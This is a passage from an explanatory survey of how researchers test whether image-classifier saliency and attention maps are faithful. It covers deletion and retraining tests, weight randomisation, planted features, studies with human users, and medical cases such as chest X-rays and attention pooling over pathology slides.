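With the black fill, the maps scored only slightly better than a random order, presumably because the fill lowered the model's confidence wherever it was applied. With attention blocked, the same maps clearly beat a random order. The paper concludes that rankings depend strongly on the type of removal. However, the two best methods' scores never differed by more than 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The type of removal had a much larger effect on whether these two methods beat chance than on which scored higher.

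Blocking attention avoids strange pixel values, but this test could favour AtMan because it resembles how AtMan makes its maps, which is by weakening attention to one token at a time. A deletion test that sets pixels to zero could favour RISE for the same reason.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test designed to deal with off-distribution inputs. A researcher hides the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top half, in every training and test image, then trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on images with hidden pixels, test images with hidden pixels are no longer off-distribution.

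Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% when a researcher hides the parts of each image that a map ranks highest. Those parts contained information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. The researcher then hides the same number of parts chosen at random. If accuracy again falls to 50%, the map was no better than chance at identifying informative parts. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings in this test.

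That result raises serious doubts about those methods, but it doesn't prove that their maps were unfaithful, because the test measures the accuracy of a new model. Suppose a dog's face and its coat each identify the breed, and the original model uses only the face. A faithful map highlights the face. After the researcher removes the face from every image, the new model can learn to use the coat, so accuracy stays high and the map looks uninformative.

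The shape of the hole can cause a similar error. A map that traces each dog's outline leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new model may learn to recognise that shape. Bai and colleagues found a shortcut like this in text classifiers, where the choice of words to highlight revealed the label.

Retraining is also expensive. Comparing five methods at four levels of removal requires 20 new models, before any repeats with different random seeds.

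### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check that takes less computation in 2018. A researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. A model with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, so if its map still outlines a dog in the image, the outline comes from the image or the method. In a related check, the researcher trains a model on shuffled labels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that some methods were insensitive to the weights or the labels.

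Researchers can also randomise one layer at a time, which affects attention maps and occlusion maps differently. A vision transformer computes its attention weights before the final classification layer, so randomising only that layer makes the predictions meaningless but leaves a raw attention map or a rollout map unchanged. An occlusion map would change, because it is computed from the model's output.

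Failing this check is more informative than passing it. A method that filled every map with fresh random numbers would pass, because no two of its maps would match. Klotz and colleagues found this problem in a test comparing a method's maps for two different classes, as Rudin did with the husky and the flute. On a scale where 1 means the maps have nothing in common, random maps scored 0.96 to 0.98 on three datasets, higher than any real method. Occlusion scored 0.73 to 0.82, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored only 0.22 to 0.29, so its maps for different classes looked much alike.

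They also used a later version of the weight test, which measures how much more disordered the maps become when the model has random weights. Occlusion scored 0.42, 0.34 and 0.25 on the three datasets, and random maps scored 0.26, 0.36 and 0.17. The small differences may reflect the size of the occluder, which was 50 pixels wide on images only 120 pixels wide in two of the datasets. Maps made with such a large occluder are smooth whatever the weights are.

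### Overlap with regions that people marked

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. Nishankar and colleagues found that this test is too easy on ImageNet photographs, where the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. Grad-CAM scored 100% on three of their eight networks.

They then measured how much of each map's total fell inside the object's exact outline, which covers 18% of the image on average. Grad-CAM scored 51%, 55% and 60% on the same three networks. No gradient or Grad-CAM method exceeded 60% on any network, so even the best one placed about 40% of its total outside the object on average. They didn't compute this figure for occlusion or attention.

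Overlap becomes meaningless when the target fills the picture. If an entire satellite image shows forest, every map scores 100%. In one dataset that Klotz and colleagues used, all five methods placed between 48% and 50% of their top-ranked pixels in the marked region, compared with 47% for random maps.

The main problem with overlap scores is that the model may not be using the object, however accurately it is outlined. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and gets a low score, while a method that always outlines the most prominent object gets a high one. High overlap therefore shows that a map is plausible. It is evidence of faithfulness only if something else, such as an experiment that moves boats onto other backgrounds, shows that the model uses the object.

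### Planting a feature whose role is known

If researchers build the data themselves, they don't have to guess what the model uses. Suppose they paste a red or blue square at a random position in each photograph and label the photograph only by the square's colour. A model that labels new images correctly must use the square, so a map that highlights something else is wrong, even if it looks sensible. FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI, two benchmarks that Nishankar and colleagues list, use synthetic images so that the right answers are known.

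Researchers who plant a feature in images still need to test whether the model uses it. In the images of Dembinsky and colleagues, the garment and the coloured square both helped to predict the class, so researchers would have to change the square's colour and watch the output to see how much a particular model relied on it.

A second model, trained on images where the feature is unrelated to the label, is a useful control. A faithful method should highlight the feature for the first model but not for the second. Without such a control, the watermark maps in *Feature salience* would have looked like evidence of a learned shortcut.

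Planted features can also expose particular weaknesses. For example, planting two squares that carry the same information in each image would test how a method handles redundant evidence. But a method that finds a coloured square may still fail on natural images, where the evidence can be texture spread over the whole image.

### Rankings that change with the model

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on the same 1,000 photographs. The table gives pointing-game scores for three of their networks. EfficientViT-B2 is a transformer that replaces softmax attention with a formula that needs less computation and has no classification token, so rollout doesn't apply to it.

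| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 95% | 76% | 88% |
| RISE | 82% | 73% | 78% |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 55% |
| AttnLRP | – | 83% | – |
| Attention rollout | – | 64% | – |
| Random point | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Grad-CAM was among the best methods on ResNet-50 and the worst on EfficientViT-B2, where it did worse than a random point. Occlusion stayed above chance on all eight networks. The rank correlation between how two networks ordered the methods averaged only 0.35 across all pairs of networks. A method's success on a CNN therefore only weakly predicts its success on a transformer.

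Rollout barely beat chance in this test. But on ViT-B/16, its maps changed less than any other method's when the researchers altered the input slightly. Its maps were nearly flat, which helps to explain both results.

One of their faithfulness tests could not distinguish between the methods. It hides 224 random pixels, 20 times per image, and correlates the drop in the output with the total map score of the hidden pixels. The average correlation for every method and network was between –0.072 and 0.085. The test may be too weak, because 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image. Across images, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, which is close to the 0.23 expected by chance from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers.

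### Rankings that change with the test

Jia and colleagues also tested their four types of model on photographs of manufactured products, such as carpets and transistors, with the defects outlined. The models had to tell defective products from good ones. The table compares each model's usual method with RISE on 200 photographs of defective products. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area, as for DINO's object outlines.

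| Model and usual method | Deletion (lower is better), usual / RISE | Insertion (higher is better), usual / RISE | Overlap (higher is better), usual / RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 / 0.886 | 0.846 / 0.905 | 0.133 / 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 / 0.709 | 0.909 / 0.927 | 0.102 / 0.162 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 / 0.938 | 0.944 / 0.937 | 0.141 / 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 / 0.656 | 0.855 / 0.792 | 0.244 / 0.116 |

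For every model, the method with the better deletion score had the worse overlap score. It also had the worse insertion score for every model except DenseNet-121. Someone who reported only one column could therefore recommend either method for most of these models, depending on which column they chose. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

RISE beat every other method on the wafers but lost the deletion test on three of the four models here, so using the same fill as the test does not guarantee a good score. Jia and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training on ImageNet gave them different internal features. Scattered blank pixels may also look like damage, which would keep the probability of "defective" high as the test removes more of the image. Scoring the same maps with a more natural fill would help check this.

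Rollout's results varied just as much. On the wafers, it did much better than the last layer's attention weights, with a deletion area of 0.211 against their 0.367 over three training runs. On the breast scans, with attention blocked, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* found almost no difference between the two (0.413 and 0.407). Both did better than a random order (0.512) but much worse than Grad-CAM (0.336).

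Part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from using a different map for each class. When the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475, behind both attention methods. The test measured the probability of one class, so a method that makes a map for that specific class has an advantage. The test set had just 116 scans, and the model classified only 57% of them correctly, so these results may not apply to a stronger model.

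Klotz and colleagues used two faithfulness tests, and occlusion did well in one of them. That test correlates map scores with the drop in the model's output when pixels are hidden. Occlusion averaged 0.73 over three datasets, the highest of five methods, while random maps averaged 0.40. The other test removed whole image segments in order of importance. In that test, occlusion came last of the five methods on satellite images with ten spectral bands, scoring 0.48 against 0.44 for random maps. The occluder set every band to zero, although some bands rarely contain zeros in practice.

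They also tested how reliable the scores are, counting a score as reliable if it changed little under slight noise but changed clearly when a larger disturbance changed the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two overlap scores were the least reliable, at 0.51 and 0.52, and the two faithfulness scores reached 0.56 and 0.60. Two measures of how stable a map is under small changes to the image were the most reliable, at 0.68 and 0.79.

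Stability is a weak reason to choose a method. In one of the stability tests, random maps beat every real method on two of the three datasets. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's wafer maps had average stability scores of 0.83 and 0.89 on the two CNNs, but the maps highlighted nearly the same corner of every wafer, wherever the defect was. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that a score can be reliable without being valid.

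### What a good score allows a user to claim

A good deletion score supports a specific claim. For the breast MRI model, the claim is that removing patches in Grad-CAM's order lowered the model's confidence faster, on average, than removing them at random. This applies to that model, scans like those in the test set, and removal by blocking attention. The claim would be stronger if it also held with a fill that wasn't used to make the map, and if insertion gave the same result.

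An average score doesn't show whether the map for a particular scan is right. A user can check that map by hiding the region it highlights and, as a control, hiding random regions of the same size. If the prediction changes only when the highlighted region is hidden, then the prediction depended on that region under that type of removal. The model may still have used other parts of the scan, or used the region for a bad reason.

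## What people learn from the maps, with cases from medicine

A researcher can compute a deletion or overlap score without showing the map to anyone. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whether people who had studied a classifier's maps could predict its answers on new images. It compared six methods, including occlusion but not attention maps.

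### Predicting a classifier's answers

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw a map with each study image, while one group saw no maps. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map might have revealed the answer. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier.

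Each group had about 30 people for each of three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, another classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, ResNet-50 classified two kinds of fox that it often confused. The table gives the share of the classifier's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image.

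| Maps shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Occlusion maps improved people's accuracy in predicting the husky classifier's answers by about 13 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Someone who sees snow highlighted in several photographs can guess that the classifier will call the next animal in snow a wolf. The unrelated maps didn't help, so the gain probably didn't come from participants paying more attention when given any map.

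On the leaves, the 7-point improvement with occlusion maps was not statistically significant. The improvement with Integrated Gradients was significant, but its average of 83.4% was less than a point above the average for occlusion maps. Because the groups were so small, these results are weak evidence that one method is more useful than the other for this task.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what the classifier responds to there. If the maps for both foxes highlight the ears, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their length, colour or shape. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike, but the study had only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

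In the same study, maps with better deletion scores were no more useful to people and, if anything, were slightly less useful. A faithful map can therefore be hard to learn from, perhaps because its pattern is too complicated or because location alone doesn't explain the decision. The participants were members of the public who had studied only 15 images, so an engineer or a doctor with more experience of the model might learn more from the same maps.

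Attention maps can have the opposite problem, since people in Pruthi and colleagues' study drew clear but wrong conclusions from them.

### Finding an unknown shortcut

The husky photographs contained the background that the classifier relied on, so the maps could reveal the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what shortcut to look for. They asked 200 people to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts.

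Participants who saw no explanations gave a classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names, rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective for people who hadn't been warned. However, unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a sound classifier a median of 4, so the maps may have made them somewhat more cautious about the faulty one.

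This study included neither occlusion nor attention maps, so its ratings don't show how people would have used them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

One of the limits that Adebayo and colleagues describe does apply to occlusion and attention maps, because each map is made from a single image. They trained a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty. Neither kind of map can highlight the tag in an X-ray that doesn't have one, so a user who studies only untagged X-rays won't see the shortcut, however faithful the maps are.

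The false alarms the study found in gradient maps are less likely with occlusion maps. The study compared gradient maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. Across four gradient methods, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for a model that relied on the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for one that did not. Hiding the tag shouldn't change the second model's output much, unless the pixels that replace it disturb the model. Occlusion maps might therefore distinguish the two models better, though the study didn't test this.

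Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their models relied on shortcuts. They added the suspected feature to images and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with that feature. A user who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can run the same test without a map.

### Chest X-rays

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared maps of chest X-rays with radiologists' markings. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the study, which tested seven methods, including occlusion, on 10 conditions, such as lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and oedema. The researchers also compared markings by different radiologists to judge how well a person could do.

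All seven methods located disease less accurately than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes.

Small abnormalities are especially hard to outline with a coarse map. Suppose a lesion fills a square 16 pixels wide, and a map highlights a square 48 pixels wide, centred on the lesion. The lesion covers only 256 of the 2,304 highlighted pixels, an overlap of 0.11. An occlusion map made with a large occluder has this problem even if the model uses only the lesion.

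If a hospital uses the map to show doctors where the disease is, poor overlap with the diseased area is a serious fault whatever the cause. But the mismatch may be the most useful result for an engineer studying how the model works. For example, a model might recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A map that highlights the tube would miss the disease but correctly show what the model relied on. Hiding the tube and the collapsed area separately would show which one the prediction depends on.

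### Attention over thousands of tissue tiles

Digital images of tissue slides are far larger than X-ray images. *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer* gives the example of images larger than 60,000 by 40,000 pixels, which an ordinary CNN can't process whole, so researchers cut them into small square tiles. An image of 60,000 by 40,000 pixels has about 36,600 tiles if each is 256 pixels wide, although many may contain only blank glass.

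A pretrained network turns each tile into a vector $h_k$. A second, smaller network then combines the vectors by attention pooling:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(w^\top \tanh(V h_k))}{\sum_j \exp(w^\top \tanh(V h_j))}, \qquad z = \sum_k a_k h_k .$$

This is additive attention with learned constants $w$ and $V$. A classifier predicts the diagnosis from the weighted average $z$. Each training slide needs only one label, such as "contains cancer", because the network learns how much weight to give each tile. *Multiple Instance Learning for WSI* explains that researchers colour the tiles by their weights to make a heat map of the parts responsible for the classification.

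A common objection to attention maps is that each weight applies to a vector that already mixes information from other parts of the input. This objection is weaker for slide models, because the pretrained network usually processes each tile separately, so each weight applies to a vector that describes only that tile. In the 2019 dispute over text classifiers, attention also did better as an explanation when the models kept words separate. The objection applies fully to some newer slide models, which use transformers to mix information between tiles.

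A tile's attention weight doesn't show which prediction the tile supports. Suppose a model's risk score for a patient is the weighted average of the scores of three tiles from a tissue slide. The tiles have attention weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and scores of –1, 3 and 1, so the patient's risk score is 0.8. Removing the tile with the most attention and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises the risk score to 2.6. The brightest tile in the attention map was therefore lowering the predicted risk.

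The colours can also exaggerate small differences. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* coloured its maps by the rank of each tile's weight, so the top tile is equally bright whether its weight is 0.5 or 0.0002. With 10,000 tiles, 0.0002 is only twice an equal share. The paper used these maps only for a preliminary look.

Other studies draw stronger conclusions from the maps. *Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset* examined high-attention tiles to find out what its model had learned about mutations in EGFR, a gene important in lung cancer. Tumour tiles had the highest median attention. But the attention model predicted the mutation better than models limited to tumour tissue, so it may have used evidence from elsewhere on the slide. The improvement could also have come from how the model combined tiles, and a removal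 experiment would be needed to find out.

### Removing and adding tissue

Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed such an experiment, called HIPPO, in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*. A researcher removes chosen tiles from a slide, or adds tiles from elsewhere, and measures how the prediction changes. The pooling step accepts any number of tiles in any order, so removed tiles don't need a fill value. A researcher can also reuse the tile vectors and rerun only the small final network, so each test takes little compute.

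Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested models that detect whether breast cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists had outlined the tumours, so the team could remove every tile that touched one. A model that depends on tumour tissue should then classify the slide as negative.

The most accurate model classified the original test slides perfectly. After the tumours were removed, it classified only 73% of the formerly positive slides as negative, and only 59% of those that had contained large metastases. In the rest, tissue outside the outlined tumour was enough for the model to classify the slide as positive. Neither its accuracy nor its attention map could have shown this, because a model can give the tumour the most attention and still reach the same answer without it.

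The corresponding figures for four other models ranged from 86% to 92%. A higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because one that called every slide negative would score 100%. The model that scored 88% had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative slides) of only 0.769 on the original slides, so it may have missed some of these tumours even when they were still present.

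Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested the most accurate model by removing progressively wider margins around each tumour. The model gave negative predictions more often as the margin grew. The researchers suggest that the cancer had altered the surrounding tissue and that the model had learned to recognise these changes. Tumour cells outside the pathologists' outlines could produce the same pattern. Using the changes isn't necessarily a fault if they are a reliable sign of cancer, but doctors would need to know that the model isn't relying only on the tumour.

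HIPPO avoids grey squares, but the altered slides can still be unusual. Tissue changed by a nearby metastasis normally appears alongside it, so the model may never have been trained on one without the other. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues call the altered sets of tiles valid inputs because the model can process them without spatial artefacts, but this does not show that such combinations occur in patients.

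They also found that some models were surprisingly insensitive to small tumours. In models that predict patients' outcomes, some high-attention regions had the opposite of the expected effect, as the brightest area did in the risk example. In models that predict a mutation in brain tumours, HIPPO identified the regions that caused missed cases more reliably than attention did.

In another experiment, researchers added tiles containing a patient's own immune cells to slides of melanoma, a skin cancer. The model then predicted a better outlook for some patients. This shows how the model responds to immune cells and could help identify patients to study, but it doesn't show that a treatment would help them.

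The breast-cancer study that coloured tiles by rank also used HIPPO on slides its models had rated as high risk for recurrence. The researchers removed the tumour from the images to test whether it was necessary for that rating, and kept only the tumour to test whether it was sufficient. They concluded that it was both. They took the tumour outlines from pen marks on the glass, so the result applies to fairly large areas rather than particular cells.

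### Choosing and checking a pathology map

Many researchers still treat attention weights as a measure of importance. *SCALE* (2026) describes attention models as giving more weight to regions that contribute strongly to the prediction. It uses attention to choose where to edit a slide, then generates altered tissue that changes the model's answer. Six pathologists assessed the generated tissue without knowing which method had produced it. They could judge whether the tissue looked realistic and fit the intended diagnosis, but the edits may have missed other regions that mattered to the model because their locations were chosen by attention.

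*CAR-MIL* (2026) tries to make attention weights more informative during training. It trains a second set of weights to give a different prediction while staying close to the first set. If small changes in the weights can alter the prediction, the prediction depends more closely on them. Jain and Wallace did the opposite, searching for very different weights that gave the same prediction. *CAR-MIL* reports more reliable attention on artificial data where the important pieces were known.

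BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that researchers widely use heat maps of pathology slides to check models and find signs of disease, but have barely studied whether the maps are valid (2026). It describes a benchmark that tests six explanation methods without extra labels from pathologists.

Innani and colleagues advise pathologists to treat attention as evidence of association and to test highlighted regions by changing or removing them. They also recommend comparing attention maps with experts' markings and checking whether the maps stay stable across scanners, stains and hospitals. For occlusion, they suggest using several mask sizes and realistic changes, such as blurring a region, filling it from neighbouring tissue or varying the stain. Blurring or filling a region can leave some of the evidence in place, as it can in photographs.

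They also recommend publishing at least one gradient-based map and one perturbation-based map, such as Grad-CAM and occlusion, and describing where they disagree. This is useful because the methods tend to fail for different reasons. When the maps agree, researchers still need to check whether the model relies on relevant features, since both maps could correctly highlight a pen mark that the model uses as a shortcut.

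Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered explainability desirable but not essential for AI tests of cancer tissue. The panel required evidence that the tests perform well and remain reliable in new settings. Innani and colleagues consider explainability more important in high-stakes decisions, but also call for studies of how pathologists use the maps.

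### Comparing maps with human gaze

Researchers have also compared maps with where people look. In 2016, Das and colleagues gave people a blurred photograph and a question about it, and let them sharpen the parts they needed to answer it. The regions they sharpened only weakly matched the attention maps of question-answering models.

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking data for photographs of birds, chest X-rays and pictures of facial expressions. They compared CNNs, vision transformers and Vision Mamba, which processes an image as a sequence and carries information forward in a running state. They made their maps with Grad-CAM and two related methods for CNNs, and with versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for the other models. They didn't use raw attention weights or a sliding occluder.

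The CNN maps were more diffuse, while the transformer maps highlighted finer details. The explanation method changed along with the model, so it may account for part of this difference. Grad-CAM produces coarse maps even when a CNN responds to a small detail.

The choice of similarity measure also affected the results. For Vision Mamba, Stefani and colleagues found that a map could overlap almost perfectly with human gaze while its correlation with gaze was close to zero. For example, suppose people divide their gaze among four regions in shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, while a map gives the same regions 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is only 0.01 out of a possible 0.69, so they look almost identical. But their correlation is zero, because knowing which regions people looked at more doesn't help to predict which ones the map scored higher. A map can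 therefore do well on measures of overlap by spreading its score over most of the image.

Stefani and colleagues treat human gaze as ground truth. But a map that matches human gaze or overlaps with marked regions isn't necessarily faithful to the model, which may identify a bird by the branch it sits on while people look at the bird.

Gaze is also an incomplete record of which parts of an image people use. A radiologist may look at a healthy part of the lung to rule out disease, or notice something without looking directly at it. So even a map that matched gaze perfectly would not show which regions affected the radiologist's diagnosis.
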